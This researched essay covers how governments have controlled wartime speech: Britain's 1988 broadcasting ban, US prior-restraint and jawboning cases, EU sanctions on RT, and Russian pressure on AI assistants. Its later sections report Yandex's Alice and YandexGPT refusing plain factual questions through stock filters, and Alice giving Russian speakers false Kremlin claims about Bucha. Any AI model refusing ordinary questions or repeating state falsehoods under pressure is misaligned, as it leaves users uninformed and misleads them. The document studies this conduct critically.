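On 19 October 1988 Home Secretary Douglas Hurd turned to legal compulsion, sending formal notices to the BBC, under its licence, and to the Independent Broadcasting Authority, which regulated commercial stations, under the Broadcasting Act. The text sent to Dublin by the Irish Embassy (1988) shows that the notices barred "direct statements" by representatives of the banned paramilitary groups and of three organisations that were then legal: Sinn Féin, Republican Sinn Féin and the loyalist Ulster Defence Association. They also barred statements by anyone else that supported these groups. They exempted proceedings in Parliament and, in part, elections.

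Hurd wanted to deny supporters of terrorism a platform, so the ban was a form of opinion control. Those affected included Mitchel McLaughlin, a Derry councillor and his party's spokesman on the economy. Labour's Roy Hattersley called the ban counter-productive on the day Hurd announced it.

The BBC objected to the ban but obeyed it. Its impartiality policy could not override a direction under its licence, and a station that defied the notices risked losing the right to broadcast. Broadcasters looked for what the wording still allowed. The Home Office confirmed within days that the ban covered a speaker's own voice but not reports of what the speaker had said, so a programme could show a Sinn Féin politician talking while an actor read the same words or subtitles displayed them.

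Some actors imitated the politicians' voices, so viewers received almost everything they had said. This made the ban look absurd, but producers still needed time to add the actor's voice, which ruled out ordinary live interviews. A politician answering through an actor also could not show hesitation or feeling in the same way. Broadcasters had to decide whether a party member was speaking for the party or only as a local resident or councillor.

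Broadcasters sometimes censored more than the 1988 ban required, or at least interpreted it cautiously. In September 1992 the BBC subtitled part of what Bernadette McAliskey said in a studio discussion about political violence, instead of broadcasting her voice. She did not belong to Sinn Féin, but a senior editor had decided that her remarks fell under the ban. She asked a court to review the decision, according to Statewatch's *NI*.

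### The Brind judgment

Donald Brind and other journalists challenged the ban in court, arguing that it was unreasonable, out of proportion to its purpose and contrary to Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against them in *R v. Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Brind* (1991).

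Parliament had not yet made the European Convention on Human Rights part of British law. The judges held that a minister with broad powers under a statute did not have to use them in line with the convention. They asked only whether a reasonable home secretary could have imposed the ban, not whether it was proportionate, and found that he could. Lord Bridge remarked on how narrow the restriction was, since viewers could still see the speaker and learn what he had said.

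The actors' voices weakened the ban by letting the public hear the arguments, but they also hurt the broadcasters' case by making the interference look too small for a court to stop. The European Commission of Human Rights (1994), which then screened complaints for the European Court, rejected McLaughlin's case in May 1994 for similar reasons. British judges would examine such an order more strictly today, because the Human Rights Act of 1998 lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts.

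### What the notices to viewers achieved

British broadcasters told audiences when the 1988 ban affected a report, either in an announcement or in a caption explaining that an actor was speaking. Viewers therefore knew that the government was responsible for the missing voice, and could blame ministers rather than suspect the BBC of taking sides. Because the changes were visible, people could also challenge them, as McAliskey did over her subtitles. Israeli editors, by contrast, may not reveal the censor's cuts, and the explanation given for withdrawing Lee-Wright's film in 1985 was misleading.

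Viewers could not learn from the notices about interviews that producers had decided were not worth the trouble of recording. The notices also did not get the ban lifted. In October 1992, on the ban's fourth anniversary, the BBC's director-general, Sir Michael Checkland, asked the government to review it, according to The Independent's *BBC demands end to Ulster ban*. Prime Minister John Major ended the ban in September 1994, about two weeks after the IRA announced a ceasefire.

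## What courts in the United States and the European Union have allowed

The judges in the Brind case asked only whether a reasonable minister could have imposed the British broadcasting ban. American courts require a much stronger justification before they let a government stop a publication in advance, although they have left it more room to punish publishers afterwards. The European Union's General Court has upheld a ban imposed on an entire broadcaster for its coverage of a war. No court seems to have ruled on an order about what an AI assistant may tell the public about a war, so developers and officials have to reason from older cases.

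### Orders not to publish

The American rule against prior restraint comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The Saturday Press, a Minneapolis scandal sheet, had accused the mayor and others of taking orders from gangsters, in viciously antisemitic language, and a state court barred its publisher, J. M. Near, from publishing more issues. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law behind that order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent prior restraint, and that punishment after publication was the right remedy for abuses.

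Hughes allowed a few exceptions. In wartime, he wrote, no one would question that a government might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". These are operational secrets, and the voluntary codes of 1917 and 1942 covered them too. But he also wrote that a government might prevent "actual obstruction to its recruiting service", which the Post Office had accused The Masses of causing. The case before Hughes had nothing to do with a war, so he did not have to explain how a judge should tell obstruction from an angry editorial.

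Forty years later the government tried to use an exception of this kind. On 13 June 1971 the New York Times began publishing extracts from a secret Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam, which Daniel Ellsberg, one of its contributors, had copied. The Washington Post soon followed. President Richard Nixon's administration asked the courts to stop both papers, and judges temporarily blocked further articles while they considered the request. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971).

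The Court's joint opinion is three paragraphs long. It placed a "heavy burden" on the government to justify a prior restraint and found that the government had not met it, but did not define the burden. Each justice then wrote separately. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment prohibited all such orders. William Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Potter Stewart was convinced that some of the documents should stay secret, but could not say that releasing them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The three dissenters objected to the speed with which the Court had handled the case, and Justice John Harlan would have given judges very little power to question the executive's view of the danger.

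Thurgood Marshall voted with the majority because Congress had refused the president this power in 1917, and he did not think a court should grant it. Byron White also stressed that Congress had not authorised such orders. The protection is therefore weaker than the result suggests, since a Congress at war could pass a narrow law allowing injunctions, and at least some judges would then rule differently.

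The justices also left open whether the government could prosecute the newspapers after they published. White, joined by Stewart, wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under certain secrecy laws even where the facts would not justify a prior restraint. Douglas thought the main espionage provision did not apply to the press, because Congress had used the word "publish" in other sections but not in that one. The government never charged the newspapers. It did charge Ellsberg and a colleague, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

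A developer faces the same uncertainty. One law that White cited punishes people who publish troop movements in wartime, but only if they intend the enemy to receive the information. A developer whose assistant worked out a convoy's position from public shipping data would rarely have that intent. Another law, on codes and intercepted communications, requires only that someone knowingly and willfully disclose classified information. Prosecutors would have to show what people at the company knew, which would be hard if nobody there had read the answer, but easier if officials had already warned the company about that kind of answer. White similarly said the newspapers were now "on full notice" of the government's position.

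### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government won the kind of order it had failed to get in 1971. The Progressive, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information was public. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes data on nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

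Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He accepted that some of the information was public, but said the article contained concepts he had not found in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to select and combine the relevant facts. Warren wrote that the article would not let anyone build a bomb "in the basement" but could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He compared its technical details to the troop movements in *Near*. He distinguished the Vietnam documents because they were historical, the government had shown little danger from them, and no specific statute had applied.

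Warren's main argument was that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but if he wrongly let it publish, the result might be "thermonuclear annihilation". Almost any restriction looks reasonable compared with that possibility, however unlikely. Brennan's 1971 test required certain and immediate harm, but Warren found only that the article "could possibly" help another country.

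The order failed to keep the information secret because other people pieced it together and newspapers printed it. The government then dropped its case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* By then the restriction had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

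A government that wanted to stop an AI assistant from giving out military facts would probably still cite this case. Its lawyers argued in 1979 that public information could become dangerous when someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it, and assistants do this for anyone who asks. British officials had the same worry about the airfield fences in 2025. But the Atomic Energy Act specifically allows injunctions, and White had found no such authority in the espionage laws that cover troops and ships. The case also doesn't support controlling opinions, because Warren stressed that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

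### When a request becomes a threat

Officials who want an assistant to answer differently have little reason to go to court if they can get the change through informal pressure, known as jawboning. The leading case on jawboning, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent a distributor lists of books it considered harmful to young people. The commission reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer later visited to see what the distributor had done. The commission said it was only giving advice and could not punish anyone. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had reasonably taken the notices as threats, so its compliance "was not voluntary".

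The Court applied that decision in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, disliked the National Rifle Association (NRA), a lobby for gun owners. According to the NRA's complaint, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The Court held unanimously that Vullo's conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment.

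Lower courts use four considerations to separate persuasion from coercion, and the justices accepted them as a useful guide:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has power over the company
- whether the company took the message as a threat
- whether the message referred to harmful consequences

No single factor decides a case. An official may criticise a company harshly and urge it to change, but may not use the power of the office to suppress a view. A threat can be implied, and an offer can be as coercive as a threat. The Court quoted the government's lawyer, who saw no constitutional difference between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way". A regulator also may not enforce a valid law in order to punish speech, so it made no difference that some of the NRA's insurance policies had broken the law.

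That last point would help an AI developer. Large companies usually have business before the government, such as a merger, an export licence or a privacy investigation. An official who linked one of these to the way an assistant described a war would be doing what the NRA accused Vullo of doing. But a developer that won on the principle may still get no compensation. An appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, finding that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable.

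### Why outsiders rarely prove it

A month after *Vullo*, the Court decided a second jawboning case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), without deciding whether officials had coerced the platforms. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials over pressure on platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In one of the messages in evidence, a White House official unhappy with Facebook wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." Six justices held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case.

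Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, required each plaintiff to connect a specific official to a platform's decision about that plaintiff's posts. Most could not, because the platforms had their own reasons to remove misinformation and had started restricting the plaintiffs before most of the officials' messages arrived. One plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, came closer, but she wanted an order against future pressure, and officials' contacts with the platforms had mostly subsided by the time she sued. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the three dissenters that Hines had shown enough to sue.

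Users of AI assistants would find it harder still to meet this standard, because they can't point to a deleted post. If officials persuaded a developer to play down civilian deaths in a war, the developer could say it had updated the model for its own reasons. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* also claimed a right as readers to see other people's posts. Barrett called that theory "startlingly broad" and rejected it for people with no specific connection to the speaker.

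The developer could sue much more easily, because it would have the messages and know what it had changed in response. A news site might also have a case if it learned that officials had got it removed from an assistant's list of sources. In *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, proposes requiring federal officials to disclose what they say to companies about moderating content, including on chatbots. Such a record would supply the dates and names that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

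### Missouri's letters to AI companies

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their assistants' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding ...". ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Donald Trump last. *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, from Bailey's office, also accused Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but did not list it among the assistants that ranked Trump last. Bailey argued that the answers ignored objective facts, such as Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

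He demanded internal records on how the companies selected or censored the material that went into their systems, and an explanation of whether they had trained the systems to treat political views differently. He cited Missouri's law against deceptive business practices and said the companies might lose a federal protection for platforms that host other people's content.

The letters meet most of the four tests fairly easily. Bailey could investigate the companies, he wrote of possible legal violations, and he named a specific opinion he wanted them to explain. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that an attorney general could not use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how products rank the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory "performatively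 ridiculous".

Bailey's side has a better argument than the ranking suggests, because a state could reasonably call it deception if a company advertised its assistant as neutral while secretly training it to favour one party. Officials might therefore use a developer's neutrality policy to treat every answer they disliked as a broken promise. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and under *Vullo* a valid consumer law does not excuse an attempt to suppress an opinion. Missouri had argued in *Murthy* that federal officials violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms over lawful posts.

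The companies did not make that case in public. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply to Platformer. FIRE reports that Bailey filed no lawsuit. It assumes that the letter put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers, but offers no evidence that the company did so. Douek thought the legal rule mattered little if companies had political reasons to appease officials. She also said such letters can succeed without a court victory, because they may bring out documents that embarrass the company. An attorney general could send a similar letter in wartime about an assistant's account of who started the war.

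### Whether an assistant's output counts as speech

All these protections apply to speech, and the companies cannot be sure that American courts will treat an assistant's output as speech. The main ruling so far came in a lawsuit against Character.AI by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, comparing its chatbots to characters in video games, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

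On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, refused. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were. The order has often been overstated. Conway added the words "at this stage", and she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, as AM 590 The Answer reported in *In lawsuit over teen's death*. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found the combination odd, since the company was defending listeners' rights without saying who was speaking. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the order. By July 2026 the courts had given no definitive guidance, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*

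Developers still argue that the First Amendment protects them. OpenAI has raised this defense against the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself, and xAI told a court in Colorado in 2026 that every choice in building Grok was an expressive act. In October 2026, a widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University argued that the amendment did not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

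Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, reject the developers' position. They argue that an AI's answer is a product because no one at the company wrote, read or chose it before the user saw it, so the company should be responsible for the harm it does. They also accuse companies of inconsistency for calling an output protected speech when a state wants to regulate it but blaming the machine or the user when it hurts somebody.

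Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, worries more about the alternative, in which the government could decide what an AI system may answer. FIRE goes further and says that if courts denied protection, nothing would stop officials from dictating outputs. That is probably too strong, because Conway recognised users' rights while declining to call the output speech, and an order to describe a war in the government's terms would interfere with what users can learn, whoever the speaker is. Still, a developer would much rather defend its own right than rely on its users' rights, especially since the Court was sceptical of readers' claims in *Murthy*.

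The two sides are partly arguing about different cases. A court could let a grieving parent sue over a dangerous product and still forbid the state to dictate which views that product expresses. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel that government control over viewpoints was probably the largest First Amendment danger in this field. She said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but she did not think that all output was speech or that none was.

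The Supreme Court drew a similar line for social media in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). As Stanger and Schneier describe it, the decision protects a platform's selection of posts when the selection follows the platform's own editorial standards, but leaves open whether the same protection covers an algorithm that only follows users' preferences. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand that selection to an AI tool. On this reasoning, an AI developer could more easily defend a choice its staff had made and written down, such as an instruction to call an invasion an invasion, than a sentence the model had produced and nobody had foreseen.

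In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose treated a platform's decision to block content as protected but its recommendations as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the ruling. The case did not involve AI assistants, but if judges extended the distinction to them, a developer might have a stronger right to refuse a question about a war than to answer it.

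### The government's own assistant

The First Amendment does not prevent a government from editing an assistant that it runs. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov, a site meant to be a single starting point for federal services. When asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". Trump has long claimed the opposite. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, shared a screenshot of the chatbot's statement that Joe Biden had won.

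The next day the chatbot answered the same question about fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." According to an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the service. The chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever, so if officials did intervene, they probably blocked a topic rather than making the chatbot agree with the president.

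Even a deliberate change would probably have been lawful. In *Vullo* the Court repeated that a government speaking for itself can "select the views that it wants to express". The same rule would let an official assistant give only the government's account of a war, as a Pentagon press release does. But people may treat a chatbot as a reference work and not notice that the government that owns it is a party to the dispute. Checking its answers against a private assistant helps only if officials have not pressed that assistant to give the same answers.

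### The president's emergency power

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the law that made American station owners fear a takeover in 1942, gives the president a more drastic option. If the president proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, he can close radio stations or put them under the control of a government department, with compensation for the owners. Congress extended the power to wire communications in January 1942. The conditions for wire communications are stricter, since the president must proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States, and Congress can end the power early.

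Whether the act covers an AI service depends mainly on what counts as a "facility or station for wire communication". The act defines wire communication broadly, as sending writing, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, and includes services "incidental to such transmission". A government lawyer could argue that an assistant sends text over cables and that its data centre is therefore a facility. The developer could reply that it uses the network as a newspaper does when it takes orders by telephone, and that Congress in 1942 had in mind the companies that ran the wires.

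The developer's reading seems better. Section 706 belongs to a law about carriers and broadcasters, and the Supreme Court has recently asked for clear language from Congress before accepting a sweeping new use of an old statute. The internet connections an assistant depends on fit the text much better than the assistant itself does. A president might therefore be able to cut off access to an assistant without any power over the company that made it. The Defense Production Act, which came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, is a separate power over what companies produce.

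Closing a network would also be a poor way to change one of an AI assistant's answers. Taking control of a service would allow more specific changes, but the First Amendment would still apply, and a judge would want to know why protecting the government's communications required controlling opinions. The power might be more useful as a threat, but an official who mentioned section 706 to a developer while complaining about its assistant's answers would give the developer a strong case under *Vullo*.

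### The European ban on RT and Sputnik

The European Union took a different course after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 1 March the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a regulation against RT and Sputnik, two outlets that the Russian state funds and controls. From the next day, it banned anyone in the EU from broadcasting content from Sputnik or from RT's English, German, French, Spanish and British channels, or helping others to do so. The ban covers distribution "by any means", including cable, satellite, internet providers, video platforms and apps. The Council justified it as a response to propaganda that supported the invasion and threatened public order in the EU.

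The ban used legal compulsion to control opinion. The Council argued that Russia used the channels as an instrument of the war, not that they had revealed where Ukrainian troops were. That argument brings the ban closer to a military measure, but governments have also made it about domestic critics, as American officials did in the First World War.

RT France, a channel based near Paris, challenged the ban in *RT France v Council*. It argued that only the French media regulator could take it off the air, that the Council had not heard its side first, and that the ban violated the freedom of expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The General Court, which hears such cases first, dismissed the challenge on 27 July 2022. It held that the Council could act under its foreign policy powers and that national regulators could not have achieved the same result across the EU quickly enough.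 It also accepted that the urgency justified acting without a hearing.

On freedom of expression, the court asked whether the ban had a legal basis, pursued a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. It noted that RT France was under Russian state control and that its programmes had largely presented the invasion in the Russian government's terms. It considered the ban proportionate because it was temporary and reversible, and because the channel's staff could still do research and interviews. It also took into account that international law forbids propaganda for war.

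The court examined the ban more closely than British judges had examined the one in *Brind*. But the ban seems less limited in practice than the court suggested, since a television channel that may conduct interviews but not show them has lost its purpose. The ban also covers everything the channels might broadcast, true or false, so in American terms it is a prior restraint of the broadest kind. In *Near*, the US Supreme Court rejected a ban on a newspaper's future issues even though its past ones had been vile.

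American courts have been more willing to accept restrictions based on foreign ownership. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Stanger and Schneier note that the Court based its decision on national security and left larger questions about new technology for later. A similar law could apply to an AI assistant from an enemy country without mentioning its answers.

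### Search engines and chatbots under the ban

Although the regulation does not name search engines, the European Commission, the EU's executive, told Google in March 2022 that it had to remove links to RT and Sputnik, and the short extracts beneath them, from results for users in the EU. Google passed the message to Lumen, a public database of removal requests. The Commission reasoned that the regulation's list of examples was not exhaustive and that search engines played a major role in making the banned content available. It also said that platforms had to delete posts in which individuals reproduced that content. The Commission's interpretation does not bind courts, and *RT France* did not settle whether it was correct.

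If that interpretation is right, an assistant that searches the web and answers with an extract and a link from RT is probably covered too, because the user gets much the same thing as from a search engine. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The group included outlets that the EU had not banned, so not every citation was a possible breach.

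The ban is harder to apply when a model trained on RT articles repeats their claims in its own words. The regulation covers "content by" the listed outlets, and a claim that many other people also make is hard to attribute to one of those outlets. EU sanctions law also excuses people who had no reasonable cause to suspect they were breaking it. A developer could plausibly use this defense for a sentence generated by a model trained on billions of documents, but not for a link with RT's name in it.

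A German decision may weaken that defence. In May 2026 a Munich court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an AI-written summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams. According to Stanger and Schneier, the court held Google responsible for the summary and refused to treat it as a host of other people's content. Although the case did not concern sanctions, a developer that European courts hold responsible for its assistant's words would find it harder to argue that it had only passed on what it found. It might then filter out everything from Russian state media, including quotations that a historian or reporter needs.

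## Russia since 2022: Yandex complies, Wikipedia refuses

Russia made it a crime to contradict its account of the war while the European Union was taking Russian state channels off the air. Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and the assistant Alice, had to work under the new laws. In 2024 officials publicly attacked the company over questions that Alice would not answer. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, rejected orders to remove material about the war.

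### The laws on "fakes" and "discrediting"

On 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion began, Russia's parliament passed a law creating two new offences, and President Vladimir Putin signed it the same day. One is knowingly spreading false information about the armed forces. The basic maximum sentence was three years in prison until parliament raised it to five in 2023. The maximum is ten years if, for example, the offender misused an official position, and 15 if the statement had grave consequences. *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users*, a study by disinformation researchers at DFRLab, notes that in practice the government decides what counts as "fake", whether or not it is true.

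The other offence, "discrediting" the armed forces, does not require a false statement. A first offence normally brings a fine of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles for an ordinary citizen and 300,000 to 500,000 for a company. A person who repeats it within a year can be imprisoned for up to five years, a maximum raised from three in 2023.

Editors knew which account the authorities would accept as true. In late February 2022 Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, had told the media to rely on official Russian sources and had objected to the words "invasion" and "war". In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for what he said about the Bucha killings in a YouTube broadcast. An AI assistant that accurately answers a question about Bucha says much the same thing, possibly to thousands of people.

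The law on "fakes" requires knowledge, as some American secrecy laws do, so a prosecutor would have to show what the developer knew about its model's answers. The law on discrediting is riskier for a developer because it could cover an answer in which every statement is true.

Both laws serve opinion control. Russia has separate laws on state secrets and treason for people who reveal military facts.

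### Yandex's concessions before Alice

Officials had been pressing Yandex over war coverage since 2008. During the war with Georgia that year, they visited its offices and demanded that search results and front-page headlines reflect the Kremlin's preferred account, according to Res Publica's *Yandex*, reposted from the EU's counter-Russian-disinformation project EUvsDisinfo. The company then kept some independence by conceding a little each year.

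A 2017 law replaced some of that bargaining with liability. It required the owners of news aggregators to check the accuracy of what they displayed, but exempted anything from media registered with the state. The law did not ban foreign newspapers, but Yandex dropped blogs and foreign media from its aggregator because it would have been liable for their mistakes.

On 16 and 17 March 2022, DFRLab searched Yandex as if from inside Russia. The top ten news results for "Ukraine" all came from Russian sites with a pro-Russian slant, and two repeated the false story that American laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. Only one of the top ten results for "protests" factually reported the anti-war protests in Russia, while every link on Google's first page discussed them. Yandex returned no pictures of Marina Ovsyannikova, a state television editor who had just interrupted the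 live news with an anti-war sign, even when DFRLab searched from an American address. DFRLab tried only a handful of terms over two days, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

Yandex told users in Russia that "some links are missing" because of Russian law. The notice resembled the captions on British television during the 1988 ban, but British viewers could still read a politician's words in the subtitles, whereas Yandex users could not tell what had been left out. Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex's news service, wrote to his old colleagues that at least 30 million Russians were seeing a front page with no war on it.

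To avoid legal trouble, Google made a smaller concession and told its Russian translators not to call the invasion a war. Roskomnadzor blocked Google News on 23 March anyway.

Complying hurt Yandex too. The European Union sanctioned its co-founder, Arkady Volozh, for helping to promote Kremlin propaganda. In 2024 Volozh and his management team, who had controlled the company through a Dutch parent, handed it to a group of Russian investors, half of them with ties to large oil and gas companies, according to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*. Volozh had lived in Israel since 2015, but the new owners and managers lived in Russia, within reach of its police and courts.

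### May 2024: officials attack silence

A few days after the sale, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of the Security Council, described on Telegram how he had questioned Yandex's chatbot. It would not give the date of an American law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, or say where a monument to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera stood. It replied that it was still learning and did not want to look stupid. He also asked for the distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukraine often shelled, and it answered 429 kilometres. When he asked again, it gave an evasive reply.

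None of these questions asked for an opinion on the war, and the last could be answered from a map. The refusals seem to have come from a filter triggered by sensitive names, or from a model that Yandex had trained to be very cautious. Medvedev called the chatbot a "terrible coward", asked whether the company was afraid of losing customers who hated Russia, and said its behaviour gave grounds "to regard its current management as foreign agents".

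Russia can label people and organisations "foreign agents" if they criticise the war or other government policies. Among other restrictions, those labelled cannot stand for election or publish advertising, a major source of income for a search company. Medvedev did not control the register of foreign agents, but nobody at Yandex could safely assume that he was only venting.

Later that month Valery Fadeyev, head of the president's Human Rights Council, complained at a forum in St Petersburg that Alice and Marusia, the social network VKontakte's assistant, avoided questions about Donbas and Bucha. He had also tried ChatGPT, expecting harsh Western propaganda, but found that it gave one side's opinion, then the other's, and a discussion. "Why do our new tools hesitate to answer?" he asked, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*.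 He denied that this was about censorship and called it a matter of the nation's attitude to its history.

Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, instead demanded that assistants give children a single answer about Bucha. He saw no sense in telling a child that one source says the Russians killed everyone there while another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake, and he did not want even teenagers to hear many points of view. His reason was that the companies sold their assistants as companions for children, but Yandex offered the same Alice to adults.

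Fadeyev and Ashmanov made different complaints, though the reports often conflate them. Fadeyev objected to silence and seemed to find ChatGPT's two-sided answer tolerable, while Ashmanov objected to that kind of answer. A developer could have satisfied both men only by giving the state's version and nothing more.

Alexander Kraynov, who ran AI development at Yandex, answered them at the forum. He said the company could tolerate mistakes on some topics but risked criminal prosecution on others. Novaya Gazeta Europe quotes him as saying, "Avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now," because a wrong answer would most likely have led to a complete ban.

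His reply shows how little room the company had. An accurate answer about Bucha could break the law on "fakes". A two-sided answer, which Ashmanov had just called unacceptable, repeated the accusation against the army. Refusing was legal, but it had brought a threat from Medvedev. Giving the official account was legally safe in Russia, but it would lose Yandex the trust of users who knew better and perhaps invite more sanctions abroad. Editors in the earlier cases could usually protect themselves by leaving a story out, and neither Burleson in 1917 nor the Israeli censor punished a newspaper for failing to mention something. Omitting a subject is an ordinary editorial choice for a newspaper, but an assistant has to respond somehow to a direct question, so an official who asks one can see when it refuses to answer.

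### What Alice now tells Russian speakers

By January 2026 Alice had started answering questions about the war in Russian. Samokhodskyi's project Policy Genome put seven questions to six assistants in three languages, and two evaluators independently scored the 126 answers. In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of its seven answers, which included the claims that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing, that the Bucha massacre was staged and that Nazis governed Ukraine. Nilsson-Julien reports that Alice refused six of the seven questions in English, and that in Ukrainian it mostly either refused or gave the official Russian line.

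The 86% that the project reports for both results is six answers out of seven, so one different answer would have moved it by 14 percentage points. An assistant may also word its answers differently on another day. The contrast between the languages is still too large to dismiss, since the same company's product gave Russian speakers a false account of Bucha and English speakers almost nothing.

In Samokhodskyi's screen recording, Alice writes an answer in English about Bucha, and a refusal then replaces it. Accounts differ on what the first answer said. Samokhodskyi writes in *I tested Russia's AI* that it correctly named Russian forces as responsible. Res Publica quotes it more cautiously as saying that "there is no convincing evidence that Ukraine organized mass killings in Bucha", which rejects the Russian claim without naming the killers. In both versions, the model's answer contradicted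 the Kremlin, and a separate output filter probably removed it. The replacement text said that Alice might be wrong on some topics and that it was better to keep quiet.

Most of the Russian answers needed no such filter because they already agreed with the government. Yandex may have fine-tuned the model to give them, or the model may have drawn on a Russian web that the censorship laws had already purged. The test can't show which explanation is right. Samokhodskyi calls the answers an "information weapon", which implies a plan, but seven questions and a video show only what Alice told people, not who ordered it.

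The attacks of May 2024 may have caused the change, and the timing fits. In 2024 Alice would not discuss Bucha, and by 2026 it was telling Russian speakers that the massacre was staged, which is roughly what Ashmanov had asked for. But the company also changed owners and released new models in between, and nobody tested Alice with the same questions in both years. Officials may have got the answers they wanted without giving an order, because the official account was the only kind of answer that none of them had attacked.

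Russian prosecutors can act against Yandex, and its assistant Alice's answers about the war also reach people outside Russia. Yandex estimates that one household in six in Kazakhstan has a device with Alice, and more than a million of its smart speakers are in use there. Resellers also offer the speakers in the European Union.

### Refusals about politicians and pictures

Noels and colleagues, at Ghent University, studied refusals more broadly, asking 14 models about political figures rather than war. Two of the models were Russian: a version of YandexGPT, from the family of models behind Alice, and GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. Both refused very often in Russian, and both refused most often about people born in Russia. Many of the refusals were stock sentences, which suggests a filter. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former American president's son, YandexGPT replied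 that there were many sites on the topic online and offered a link to Yandex's search page.

This suggests that the companies were most careful where Russian officials were most likely to look. But YandexGPT also refused a lot in Spanish, which a policy aimed at Russian readers would not explain. Models may have refused some questions only because they lacked information about obscure politicians. The results describe models from 2024, so they better fit the period of silence that Medvedev and Fadeyev complained about than Alice's answers of 2026.

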